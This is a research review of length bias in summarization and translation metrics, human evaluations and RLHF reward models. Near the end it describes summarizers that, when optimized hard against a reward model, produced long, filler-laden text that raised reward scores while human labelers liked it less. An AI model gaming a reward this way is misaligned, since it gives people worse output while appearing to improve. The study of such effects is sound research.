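A second test changed only the length. Workers received the reference summary and were told to assume that it contained every key point. They then rated lead summaries with four different length limits.

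| Limit | Average words | Informativeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38 | 4.13 | 4.58 |
| 70 | 53 | 4.55 | 4.35 |
| 90 | 75 | 4.94 | 4.42 |
| 110 | 93 | 5.22 | 4.32 |

The longer lead summaries contain everything in the shorter ones plus the next sentences of the article, so this rise in informativeness reflects greater coverage and shouldn't be called a bias. The gain per added word also shrank, from about 0.027 points between the first and second limits to 0.016 between the third and fourth, as one would expect if reporters put the most important facts first. A test for bias would have to add words without adding information, and the pilot study didn't include one.

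The length effect still makes it hard to tell which system chooses content better. To correct for it, Sun and colleagues divided each system's informativeness rating by that of a lead summary of the same length, and Lead-3 fell from first place to fifth of six. The method is reasonable, but these results are unreliable because workers had different instructions in the test that rated the systems and the test that rated the lead summaries. Lead-3's 79-word summaries scored 3.36 in the first test, while 75-word lead summaries scored 4.94 in the second. The shortest system's summaries were also shorter than any in the second test, so Sun and colleagues had to extrapolate its baseline.

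### Ratings without the article

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, came closer to separating coverage from a general preference for long text. They built a large set of human evaluations called RoSE and compared several ways of collecting ratings. For 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, workers rated summaries from 12 systems on a scale of 1 to 5 under three conditions. The table gives the correlation across systems between average rating and average summary length.

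| What the raters saw | Correlation with length |
|---|---|
| Summary only | 0.833 |
| Summary and article | 0.875 |
| Summary and reference | −0.550 |

Raters who saw only the summary couldn't check whether it covered the article, yet they preferred the systems that wrote more. Their ratings correlated at 0.926 with those from raters who had the article. Liu and colleagues concluded that people's general preferences may strongly affect ratings meant to measure coverage. When individual raters had the article, their scores correlated more with their own scores without it (0.404) than with the scores of other raters who also had it (0.188).

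The correlation with length could have other causes, since the systems differed in more than length. Length also can't explain everything. Summaries from GPT-3 and an older model, BART, both averaged 69.5 words, but raters who had the article scored GPT-3's higher (3.76 compared with 3.52). GPT-3's summaries nevertheless included fewer of the facts in the references, 27% compared with BART's 37%.

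Liu and colleagues measured these facts with a method that leaves raters less room for general preferences. They split each reference into very small statements. For example, "Arsenal goalkeeper clattered Oscar inside the box" becomes four facts: David Ospina clattered Oscar, he plays for Arsenal, he is a goalkeeper, and the clash happened inside the box. Workers marked which facts each summary contained. The score is the share of facts present, which is a form of recall, so it rises with length.

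To adjust for this, they used a penalty for long summaries modeled on BLEU's penalty for short translations:

normalized score = exp(min(0, (1 − c/r) / α)) × share of facts present

A summary no longer than its reference keeps its full score. α is set to 2 because this value brought the correlation between the scores and lengths of individual summaries close to zero. At this value, a summary twice as long as its reference keeps 61% of its score. If the penalty were applied to word recall instead of facts, candidate C's score would fall from 0.90 to 0.55, below B's 0.80.

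The penalty treats the reference as having the right length, an assumption Sun and colleagues had rejected. Choosing α to remove the correlation also assumes that longer summaries are no better on average. If some deserve higher scores, the adjustment removes that advantage along with the bias. Liu and colleagues used the unadjusted score by default and recommended reporting length as a separate aspect of quality.

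Their results also show that systems with similar F1 scores can produce summaries that differ in length and content. GSum and GLOBAL, two of the 12 systems, had almost the same ROUGE-1 F1, 45.5 and 45.2. But GSum's summaries averaged 78 words and contained 44% of the reference facts, while GLOBAL's averaged 56 words and contained 36%. A reader might strongly prefer one or the other.

The choice of human ratings also affects which metrics look accurate. ROUGE-1 F1 ranked the 12 systems much as raters who had the reference did (τ = 0.84), but its agreement with raters who had the article was slightly negative (−0.21). Two newer metrics based on language models, BERTScore (0.78 and −0.18) and BARTScore (0.66 and −0.18), showed the same pattern. One group of raters preferred shorter summaries and the other preferred longer ones, so either length preference can look correct depending on which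 raters researchers choose.

### Metrics that compare meanings

Word overlap gives no credit for synonyms, so researchers developed metrics that compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a word or sentence, with similar meanings getting similar numbers. These metrics don't count words, but length may still affect their scores.

Sun and colleagues tested this by comparing lead summaries with their references using five kinds of embedding. For all five, similarity rose with length up to about 100 words and then leveled off or fell slightly. The rise could reflect better coverage, but *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) raises the possibility that the embeddings also encode text length. In that case, a summary with exactly the right meaning could score lower because its length differs from the reference's.

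Guo and Vosoughi studied 14 metrics, including ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR and several based on embeddings, using three neural models' summaries of news articles, how-to guides and Reddit posts. They grouped the summaries by article and reference length and made comparisons only within groups. Then they randomly reassigned the summaries so that each was scored against the reference for a different text. Since no summary was a good match for its new reference, any remaining length effect could not come from quality.

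The table shows the predicted change in score, on a scale from 0 to 100, when a summary moves up ten percentiles in length.

| Metric | News | News, shuffled | How-to guides, shuffled | Reddit, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | +0.72 | +0.46 | +0.86 | +0.30 |
| ROUGE-2 | +0.39 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +0.02 |
| METEOR | +0.72 | +0.33 | +0.47 | +0.23 |
| BLEU | +0.39 | +0.01 | +0.19 | +0.01 |
| BERTScore | +0.27 | −0.42 | −1.05 | −1.12 |

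On shuffled news, ROUGE-1 would rise by about four points from the shortest tenth of the summaries to the longest, similar to the gain Sun and colleagues found for random sentences. ROUGE-2 barely changed, because unrelated texts share few two-word sequences. Chance matches therefore can't explain most of ROUGE-2's length effect on real news summaries, which may have come from better coverage instead.

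BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. It fell with length on all three shuffled datasets. Guo and Vosoughi suggested that a text's meaning becomes diluted as the text gets longer. With real summaries, though, BERTScore rose with length for news and how-to guides and fell by 1.10 for Reddit posts. A researcher can't assume that it favors long or short summaries without checking the data.

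Shuffling is a limited test because it measures how a metric treats length in summaries of the wrong text, and the effect may differ for good summaries. For example, an extra word must have a better chance of matching the reference to raise F1 when the score is already high.

BARTScore, which was not among the 14 metrics, scores a text by the log probability a language model assigns it given another text. Adding up the log probabilities of the words would lower the score with every word, as it did in neural translation. Averaging them would remove that penalty, but the score could still vary with length if later words are easier or harder to predict. Guo and Vosoughi mention earlier work in which average BARTScores changed with the lengths of the references and the summaries.

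### Adjusting scores after the fact

Guo and Vosoughi also proposed a correction. They fitted a statistical model called a Bayesian network, which here works much like a large lookup table. It predicts a metric's score from the summarizer and the lengths of the article, the reference and the summary. For each summary, they obtained one prediction for its actual length (g) and another for the length of its reference (h). If s is the original score, then:

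adjusted score = s − α × s × (g − h) / g

Suppose a summary scores 0.40, and the model predicts 0.40 at its actual length and 0.36 at the reference length. The adjusted score is 0.36 with α = 1 and 0.39 with α = 0.25. The researchers included α because part of the difference may reflect real quality.

The best results came with α = 0.25, which raised the average agreement with the human coherence ranking by about 0.1. The 14 systems form 91 pairs, so about five more pairs were in the right order. METEOR's agreement rose from 0.30 to 0.61, but BERTScore's stayed at 0.27 and ROUGE-1's fell from 0.36 to 0.30. The researchers chose α using the same 14 systems on which they reported the improvement, so the gain would probably be smaller on new systems.

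This correction also treats the reference length as neutral. Unlike a fixed penalty, it estimates the size and direction of the length effect from data, so it can raise a long summary's BERTScore while lowering its ROUGE score. But the estimates apply only to the metric, dataset and models used to make them.

Some researchers still control for length by choosing texts of similar length. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), a study of LLM judges, used only human summaries of 95 to 105 words, partly because duplicated text can inflate ROUGE and BLEU scores.

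### Translation metrics that favor shorter output

In translation, metrics trained on human ratings have largely replaced BLEU. Some score a translation against the source text instead of a reference, an approach called quality estimation. Developers use these scores to filter training data and to choose among several translations, so a length bias in the scores can affect later systems.

In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the trained metrics MetricX-24 QE, CometKiwi and xCOMET-XL, the last two of which are relatives of the widely used COMET. They also tested several LLM judges with AutoMQM, a method that prompts the model to list a translation's errors. The human ratings behind these methods start from a perfect score and subtract points for each error. On a 100-point scale, they subtract 4 points for a minor error and 20 for a major one.

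Their first experiment used professionally corrected translations in ten languages, which they treated as free of errors. They scored the first segment of a document, usually one or two sentences, then the first two segments together, and so on up to five. Every metric in this experiment gave the five-segment text a lower average score than the single segment in every language. The second experiment compared two translations of the same passage, one longer than the other. Two professional annotators had judged each of the 1,759 pairs equal in quality, so an unbiased metric should score the shorter one higher half the time.

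| Metric | Points lost from one to five segments | Shorter chosen, from English | Shorter chosen, into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 4.0–8.0 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 1.5–5.6 | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | not tested | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| AutoMQM, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.5–9.3 | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| AutoMQM, Qwen3-8B | 5.4–13.5 | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| AutoMQM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8–8.6 | not tested | not tested |
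| AutoMQM, Gemini 2.5 Flash | not tested | 40.6% | 42.2% |

The trained metrics slightly favored the shorter translation, favoring it in 53% to 55% of pairs across both directions combined. With this many pairs, an unbiased metric would usually fall within about 2.3 points of 50% by chance, so the preference is probably real. The figures for single languages come from 66 to 108 pairs each and are too noisy to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Flash favored longer translations, and by a wider margin.

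The experiments vary length in different ways, so their results need not agree. Adding segments gives a metric more correct content to score, while rewording changes how many words express the same content. A metric could therefore give long documents lower scores and still give the wordier of two translations a higher score.

Zhang and colleagues traced the first effect in MetricX to its training data, where long translations without errors were rare, partly because errors add up with length. If each segment has an 80% chance of being error-free, a text of five segments has only a 33% chance. A metric that can't detect whether a text contains an error will therefore predict a larger total for a longer text. Larger versions of MetricX were no less biased in the rewording test, which suggests that a bigger model alone won't fix the problem.

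Having a reference reduced the effect of added segments but didn't eliminate it, possibly because the reference indicated how long a good translation should be. These experiments covered only texts of up to about 500 tokens, because some metrics can't process more. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents*, give COMET's limit as 512 tokens each for the source, translation and reference. An evaluator has to split longer texts and then choose whether to add up or average the scores of the pieces, which is another decision about length.

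To test their explanation, Zhang and colleagues retrained MetricX to predict errors per unit of length instead of total errors, so a 50-word text with one minor error and a 250-word text with five have the same target. They then multiplied the prediction by the length to recover a total. The retrained metric lost fewer points as texts grew beyond three segments. Its agreement with human ratings stayed within 1.5 points of the original's, slightly better on single sentences and slightly worse on the longest texts. Zhang and colleagues didn't report repeating the rewording test with this version, so it may still prefer the shorter of two equally good translations.

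## How did the first summarizers trained on human feedback control length?

The first summarizers trained on human feedback, in 2019 and 2020, controlled length mainly by limiting how much a system could write. One team also adjusted its final results for length. Within the limit, longer summaries could still earn higher rewards. Developers closely tested only one of the reward models for length bias, and it favored longer summaries more strongly than people did.

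### A window of 55 to 75 tokens

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, to summarize CNN/DailyMail articles and Reddit posts. The posts came from TL;DR, a dataset named after the label ("too long; didn't read") that users put on short summaries of their own posts. Those summaries were the references.

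Labelers chose the best of four machine summaries of a text, and the researchers used these choices to train the summarizer by RLHF. A penalty for moving too far from the original model's word choices kept the output readable.

The summarizer could write up to 75 tokens. Before showing a summary to labelers, the researchers drew samples until one had a line break between tokens 55 and 75, then cut the summary at that break. During reinforcement learning, a summary without such a line break got a fixed score of −1. The researchers had scaled the reward model so that the original model's summaries had a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so this penalty equaled the score of a summary one standard deviation below the mean.

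The rule therefore set a rough minimum as well as a maximum, but it didn't apply to the references, which Reddit users had written at any length they liked. The appendix prints three random Reddit examples, with these word counts:

| Subject of the post | Reference | Supervised model | Feedback-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A musician | 7 | 12 | 54 |
| A television series | 20 | 4 | 56 |
| Voting machines | 35 | 57 | 62 |

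The feedback-trained model filled its window every time, and its 62-word summary breaks off mid-sentence. The supervised model's four-word summary ("10/10 would watch again") is too short to contain 55 tokens of text, so either it ended in blank lines or the printed samples did not go through the filter.

Labelers preferred the feedback-trained model's summaries to the references for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. This worried Ziegler and colleagues, who didn't think the summaries were that good. The model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Copying kept the summaries accurate, and the researchers suspected that labelers were using it as a quick check for accuracy. Labelers also preferred the first three sentences of the text to the reference for 97% of the posts and 89% of the articles, and to the trained model's summary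 for 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

Length probably contributed to the Reddit result, although the researchers didn't list it among their explanations. In the three printed examples, the model's summaries are 1.8 to 7.7 times as long as the references. Labelers had written instructions to reward summaries that stated the important points and to penalize information that wasn't in the text, but none about length. A copied sentence could therefore add an important point and was unlikely to add a false one.

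The news articles provide a rough check on the effect of length, because their references average 53 words, about as many as fit into the window. The model had little advantage in length there, yet labelers still preferred its summaries 84% of the time, so length can't explain most of the preference on news. The preference was 12 points higher on Reddit. That difference could come from length, or from references like "Emma music gud yes very love magic", which would confuse a stranger at any length. Only a comparison at matched lengths could separate these causes, and Ziegler and colleagues didn't report one.

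### Raters who considered conciseness

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) trained news summarizers using a reward model learned from existing human ratings of 2,500 summaries. The model scored each summary against the article, without a reference summary, but the researchers still used reference summaries to control length.

One of the systems Böhm and colleagues adapted was originally trained on ROUGE. It selected sentences and rewrote them, and it earned no reward for sentences beyond the number in the reference, so training did little to encourage extra ones. The learned reward had no such rule, so Böhm and colleagues made the system stop adding sentences once its summary was 1.2 times as long as the reference, which was about the length of the original system's summaries.

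Three people then compared the two versions on 20 articles. They rated the version trained on the learned reward higher in 75% of cases and the ROUGE version higher in 15%. Because of the stopping rule, longer summaries are unlikely to explain the difference.

In a second test, five people rated summaries of 30 articles on a scale from 1 to 3. All three systems in this test copied sentences without rewriting them.

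| System | Trained on | Average tokens | ROUGE-1 F1 | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExtAbsRL | ROUGE | 94.5 | 41.5 | 1.66 |
| Refresh | ROUGE | 83.4 | 40.0 | 2.27 |
| NeuralTD | Learned reward | 85.6 | 39.6 | 2.52 |

ExtAbsRL, the system with the longest summaries, had the highest ROUGE score and the lowest human rating. Böhm and colleagues attributed its ROUGE score to length, citing Sun and colleagues. Length is probably only part of the explanation. ExtAbsRL's summaries were 11 tokens longer than Refresh's and scored 1.5 points higher, but Sun and colleagues' random sentences gained only 0.8 points between 71 and 82 words, and the gain shrinks as summaries get longer.

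The researchers had asked these raters to consider conciseness as well as information, which may be why the extra words didn't help. Repetition also lowered ExtAbsRL's average rating. Four of its 30 summaries contained redundant sentences, and those four averaged 1.2. Without them, its average would rise only to about 1.73, still far below the other two systems.

Böhm and colleagues also tried a reward model that subtracted points when a summary's sentences resembled one another. This penalizes padding but not a long summary that keeps adding new information. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.40 at most, compared with 0.51 for a general neural network without the penalty, so they used that network for training.

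### Keeping summaries between 24 and 48 tokens

In 2020, the OpenAI group used Reddit posts again, with larger models and stricter length limits. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose reference summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, a filter that would have removed the seven-word reference about the musician. They defined the task as writing the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens.

Filtering the references cut the data from 287,790 posts to 123,169, a loss of 57%. Other rules, such as one against profanity, removed some of those references, but the length rule probably removed most of them. The researchers found that references below 16 tokens were usually poor. They also checked the discarded references with their reward model, which gave them lower scores on average, equivalent to dividing their odds of winning a comparison by 1.6. The same reward model turned out to favor longer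 summaries, which weakens this check.

A 48-token limit rules out very long summaries, but a system that writes 30 tokens can still gain by writing 45. The feedback-trained models did tend to write near the top of the range, which Stiennon and colleagues attributed to labelers preferring longer summaries within the limit. Summarizers at DUC could also gain by filling their length limit, but every system there could do so, whereas the Reddit users who wrote the references didn't know there would be a limit.

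This time the instructions did mention conciseness, but it came fifth among six qualities listed in rough order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. A labeler who followed the list would therefore usually choose a longer summary that represented the post better.

Stiennon and colleagues also trained their labelers more closely than Ziegler and colleagues had. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The researchers therefore probably had much the same preference for longer summaries as the labelers.

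### Adjusting the preference rate for length

The filter also made a statistical correction possible, by ensuring that the references and the models' summaries overlapped in length. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a choice between two options, to their human comparisons. It predicted the preferred summary from the two systems that wrote the pair and the logarithm of the length ratio. As a formula, this amounts to:

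log odds that A wins = q_A − q_B + λ × log(length of A / length of B)

Here q_A and q_B measure how much labelers like each system apart from length, and λ measures how much they favor the longer summary. The regression can estimate λ because summaries from the same two systems vary in length from post to post. Setting the lengths equal makes the last term zero, which gives the adjusted preference rate:

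adjusted rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q_A − q_B)))

In an invented example, labelers prefer system A to the references 70% of the time, and A always writes 40 tokens where the reference has 32. The log odds of 70% are 0.847. If λ is 1, length contributes log(40/32), or 0.223. Subtracting that leaves 0.624, which is an adjusted rate of 65%. If λ is 2, the adjusted rate is 60%.

Adjusting for length lowered the feedback-trained models' preference rate against the references by about 5 percentage points. Labelers still preferred the larger, 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time. Length also explained about a third of the gap between this model and a supervised model of the same size.

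The two results can be consistent even though 5 points is a small part of that gap. Before the adjustment, a supervised model with about 13 billion parameters beat the references 43% of the time. If the supervised model with 6.7 billion parameters did about as well, the gap was around 27 points, and a third of it is 9. The remaining 4 points would have to come from a rise in the supervised model's rate after the adjustment, which would happen if that model wrote shorter summaries than the references.

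Like Liu and colleagues' penalty for long summaries, the regression removes the advantage that longer summaries earn by being better, along with any bias toward length. When labelers rated separate aspects of the summaries, the feedback-trained models improved most on coverage, which often takes more words. The 65% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how the model would do without its extra length, but the 5 points don't measure length bias.

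The regression also uses one λ for every pair of systems, so it assumes that extra length has the same effect on preference whichever system wrote the summary. As a check that doesn't depend on λ, Stiennon and colleagues plotted the preference rate at each summary length. The feedback-trained model did better than the supervised one at every length. This comparison is still imperfect, because the posts that one model summarizes in, say, 30 tokens may differ from those that the other summarizes in 30.

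The regression corrects the comparison after training but doesn't change the summarizer, so a person who used the 6.7-billion-parameter model would still get its longer summaries. Chatbot leaderboards later used similar regressions to correct their comparisons after training.

### News summaries half as long

Stiennon and colleagues also had their Reddit-trained models summarize CNN/DailyMail articles without further training. These summaries had about half as many tokens as those from models trained on news, so the two groups hardly overlapped in length. The researchers had labelers rate each summary from 1 to 7 instead of comparing pairs, and used linear regression to estimate how much each system's score rose with every 100 added characters.

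| Summaries | Average characters | Average score | Rise per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 | 0.38 |
| Feedback-trained on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |
| Supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 | 0.37 |
| References | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |
| T5, a larger model trained on news | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 |
| First three sentences | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 |

The feedback-trained model came within 0.15 points of the model of the same size trained on news, with summaries little more than half as long. Stiennon and colleagues suggested that it would score higher if it wrote longer summaries. That is plausible, but the regression can't establish how much higher. Extending the line to 300 characters gives a score of 6.34, higher than any system in the table. The standard deviation of this model's summary length was only 30 characters, so 300 is more than four standard deviations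 above its average. Plotting scores against length was a safer way to present the results, and the plot showed that the feedback-trained model nearly matched T5 where their lengths were similar.

The first three sentences of the article scored 0.69 points higher than the reference summaries but were 50% longer. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that cutting them to the references' length would lower their score from 6.23 to 5.68, reducing the lead to 0.14. By this estimate, length accounts for about 80% of the difference.

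The opposite adjustment is to lengthen the references to 475 characters. Their score rises by only 0.14 per 100 characters, so this would raise it to about 5.77 and leave a lead of 0.46. Length then explains only a third of the difference. Both calculations are valid, and they differ because an extra sentence is worth more in some summaries than in others. Sun and colleagues' correction had a similar weakness, since its results depended on whether one divided by the random baseline or subtracted it.

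The researchers also read the 20 of 143 comparisons in which labelers had scored the article's three opening sentences at least 3 points higher than the reference. In 13 of these, the reference omitted a key point, often because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10, it contained information that wasn't in the article. These faults have little to do with the reference's length, and leaving out the 20 cases would raise the references' relative score by about half a point.

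### A length bias in the reward model

To test the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve existing summaries with small edits. Other people then compared each edited summary with the original without knowing which was which, and the reward model scored the same pairs. The table shows how often people preferred the edited version and how often the reward model scored it higher.

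| Effect of the edit | Smaller reward model | Larger reward model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the summary shorter | 63.6% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| Made the summary longer | 86.8% | 89.2% | 88.6% |

The larger reward model agreed with people about edits that added words but undervalued those that removed them. The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for the shortening edits, 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people. The gap is 10 to 14 points, depending on the figures used.

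People also chose shortening edits less often than lengthening ones, by about 12 points. They may have favored longer text, or the shortening edits may have been smaller improvements. But the quality of the edits can't explain why the larger reward model had a wider gap, 23 points, because it scored the same pairs. The edit test is therefore better evidence of length bias than the comparisons between systems, where length and quality varied together.

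The bias may have come from the training comparisons. Longer summaries often cover more, so a reward model that can't always identify which details matter will predict labelers' choices better if it scores longer summaries somewhat higher. Because most of the edits lengthened the summary, the larger model's overall rate (83.7%) was close to people's (85.6%), and that average alone would have hidden the bias.

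Two further tests checked whether the reward models could detect padding, and the larger model did better on only one of them. In the first, the researchers compared the scores for a post's title written once and written twice in a row. The smaller model scored the single title higher 84.6% of the time, and the larger one only 58.4%. In the second, they added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where users aren't asking for advice. The smaller model scored the summary without the question higher only 34.3% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the larger one.

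The summarizer was trained on these scores, so their bias was part of its objective. The 48-token limit restricted how much the bias could lengthen summaries, and the regression later adjusted for part of the result, but neither changed how the reward model scored shorter summaries.

### ROUGE, length and probability as predictors

Stiennon and colleagues measured how well simpler scores predicted labelers' choices. They compared summaries that a single model wrote of the same text, so differences between systems couldn't affect the results. The table shows how often each method agreed with a labeler on the better summary (guessing would give 50%). Log probability is the log of the probability that the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model assigned to the summary, and the last column gives results for the larger reward model.

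| Source of the summaries | Another labeler | ROUGE | Longer summary | Log probability | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 1.3-billion supervised | 68.6% | 57.7% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 70.8% |
| Reddit, 6.7-billion supervised | 70.8% | 56.9% | 56.9% | 54.3% | 69.7% |
| Reddit, 6.7-billion feedback-trained | 60.4% | 49.9% | 55.8% | 47.3% | 62.3% |
| News, 6.7-billion supervised | 66.9% | 55.2% | 62.4% | 47.6% | 66.5% |

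ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on the supervised models' Reddit summaries, but no more often than chance on the feedback-trained model's summaries. Always choosing the longer summary matched or beat ROUGE in three of the four comparisons. On news articles, this rule's agreement rate with labelers was within 5 percentage points of a second labeler's, perhaps because the news summaries varied more in length than the Reddit ones.

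Some of ROUGE's earlier agreement with labelers may have come from length. ROUGE scored the longer summary higher in about 60% of pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, but in only 50% of pairs from the feedback-trained model, where its rankings also stopped matching labelers' preferences. Log probability was higher for the shorter summary in 64% to 74% of pairs, as expected, since each added word lowers it.

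The reward model did much better than length alone, so it had learned to use more than length. It chose the longer summary in 54% to 65% of pairs, at most 4 percentage points more often than labelers did. That small difference isn't clear evidence of bias, because individual labelers are inconsistent, which pulls their agreement with any rule toward 50%. The edit test was more informative because it separated improvements that shortened a summary from improvements that lengthened it.

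### Choosing the best of up to 2,048 summaries

Stiennon and colleagues also tested what happens when a system optimizes these metrics. They used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N summaries of a post and the system outputs the one that a metric scores highest. The model doesn't change, so the test shows the effect of the metric without the complications of reinforcement learning.

The 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model generated N candidate summaries, with N as high as 2,048, and labelers compared the chosen summaries with the references. Choosing by ROUGE improved the summaries at first, but quality peaked early and then declined. Choosing by a reward model reached a substantially higher preference rate and kept improving for longer. The published curves show preference, not length, so we can't tell from them whether choosing by ROUGE favored longer summaries or ones that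 shared more words with the reference.

Reward models also fail when a system optimizes them hard enough. The researchers trained several summarizers against an earlier reward model, varying the penalty for moving away from the supervised model. With a strong penalty, the summaries improved. As the penalty weakened, labelers liked the summaries less, but the reward model's scores kept rising.

Stiennon and colleagues described one such summarizer's output as long, low in quality and full of quirks, though it still gave the gist of each post. In one example, the reference summary is 17 words about a man in San Jose who wants to learn gymnastics. The summarizer's version is 34 words and includes "negatively effecting long term fitness progress both personally and academically thoght wise". Nearly the same phrases appear in its summaries about a broken refrigerator and an unpaid share of the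 rent.

The runaway translations from 2013, known as PRO's "monsters", averaged 261 words. These summaries stayed far shorter, but much of their text was filler. A length limit caps how many useless words a system can add, but it doesn't make the words within the limit useful.

### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). The novels were far too long for the model to process at once, so they divided each book into passages, summarized each passage, then repeatedly joined and summarized the summaries until one covered the whole book. A single model wrote the summaries at every level, and its training closely followed the procedure of Stiennon and colleagues.

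Here the model could process only 2,048 tokens at a time. To help it follow the story, its input included each new passage and as many earlier summaries as would fit. Longer summaries left room for fewer of them, a problem that doesn't arise with a single summary.

Wu and colleagues treated each summary as a separate training task, so the score for one summary had no effect on the reward for another. If a long summary of chapter 3 left no room for information that the model needed for chapter 10, training didn't penalize the summary of chapter 3. Any pressure to be brief had to come from a length limit or from labelers' judgments of each summary on its own.

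## Which remedies carried over to reward models and AI judges?

Most of the older length remedies have counterparts in today's reward models and LLM judges. Researchers openly borrowed length normalization and per-word rewards from earlier work on text generation. The paper that introduced the regression now used to correct chatbot leaderboards for length didn't cite Stiennon and colleagues, who had used a regression for this in 2020. Sun and colleagues' comparison with random sentences has no clear successor.

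### Length budgets and stated limits

DUC's organizers gave every summarizer the same length limit. A chatbot's user can set a limit in the prompt, such as 300 words or less. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, argues that evaluation prompts should also state a limit, because many prompts don't make clear how long the answer should be. For example, a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages.

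The researchers adapted AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with a baseline model's answers. They had three strong models answer each prompt, then used the shortest answer as the baseline and its word count as the length limit. An answer over the limit lost automatically. Otherwise, a GPT-4 judge chose between the two answers without seeing the limit.

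The table's last column shows each model's wins divided by the share of its answers that stayed within the limit. The two Llama-2 rows show the same base model after different training.

| Model | Over the limit | Win rate | Win rate within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3% | 29.2% | 58% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 10.2% | 38.5% | 43% |
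| Llama-2-70B, ordinary preference pairs | 65.8% | 4.6% | 13% |
| Llama-2-70B, pairs with length limits added | 7.1% | 13.6% | 15% |

Llama-3-70B-Instruct beat GPT-4 Turbo because it kept to the length limit far more often. Among responses within the limit, GPT-4 Turbo won a larger share of its comparisons, although those may have been for easier prompts. DUC did not penalize summarizers for exceeding the limit, but under the newer rule, a response that is even one word over loses the comparison.

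To train models to follow limits, the researchers added limits to existing preference pairs. If the longer answer had won, they made two copies of the pair, one with a limit that both answers met and one with a limit between the two lengths, so that the former winner became the loser. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. This tripled the Llama-2 model's win rate, but the last column hardly changed, so nearly all of the gain came from obeying the limit.

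A length limit doesn't remove the judge's length bias. The baseline answer is exactly as long as the limit, so an answer within the limit is never longer than the baseline. But if the judge prefers longer answers, a model still benefits from writing up to the limit, as summarizers at DUC did.

The paper cites earlier work on training summarizers to write to a requested length, but not DUC's evaluations. Its violation rates are for models from 2024 and earlier, and newer models may follow length limits better.

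### The brevity penalty and length penalties in rewards

BLEU penalizes short output because precision favors it. Reward models usually favor long output, so their developers needed a penalty for long output instead. Singhal, Xu and colleagues tested one in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) after finding how much RLHF relied on length. They sorted answers into groups of similar length and compared rewards within each group before and after training. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, a set of questions that need long answers, compared with 53% on technical questions from the website Stack Exchange.

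Their penalty changes the reward R of an answer with c tokens to:

R′ = R + (1 − c/N) × σ

N is the intended maximum length, and σ is a running average of the standard deviation of the rewards. An answer half as long as N gains half a standard deviation, while one twice as long as N loses a full one. BLEU multiplies its score by a brevity penalty and does not penalize long outputs, whereas this formula adds a term that changes with every token.

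The term 1 − c/N is the same as NIST's brevity bonus from 2002, except that NIST set the bonus to zero for summaries at or above the target length. Both have the weakness of giving the largest bonus to an empty output. Singhal and colleagues don't cite NIST's formula, but compare their penalty to Murray and Chiang's word reward, which corrected translations that were too short. Every answer in a batch has the same σ, so their penalty effectively subtracts σ/N for each token, much as Murray and Chiang's reward added γ for each word.

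The penalty worked on only one of three datasets. On WebGPT and Stack Exchange, training with it failed to raise the reward. On the third, a set of conversations, ordinary RLHF lengthened the average answer from 59 tokens to 94, and RLHF with the penalty lengthened it to 72. Against the ordinary RLHF model, LLM judges preferred the penalized model's answers in 44% of comparisons and the pre-RLHF model's in 37%, so the penalized model kept about half of the improvement. Singhal and colleagues pointed out that these judges may also favor length, which would make the penalized model look worse than it was.

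More recent penalties often depend on the length of a competing answer. *SERL* (2025) describes a method that rewards an answer for every comparison it wins against other answers to the same prompt. Each win counts as:

β = length of the losing answer / length of the winning answer

A winner that is 20% longer than its opponent earns 0.83 of a win, and one that is 20% shorter earns 1.25. This is closer in form to BLEU's penalty, which also multiplies the score by a factor based on a length ratio. The method also ignores comparisons between answers whose lengths differ too much. Nakov and colleagues had similarly rejected pairs whose lengths differed by more than five words to eliminate PRO's "monsters".

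A penalty can control length and still have harmful side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens while training a small Llama model, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty (λ = 0), confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the changes, not RLHF itself.

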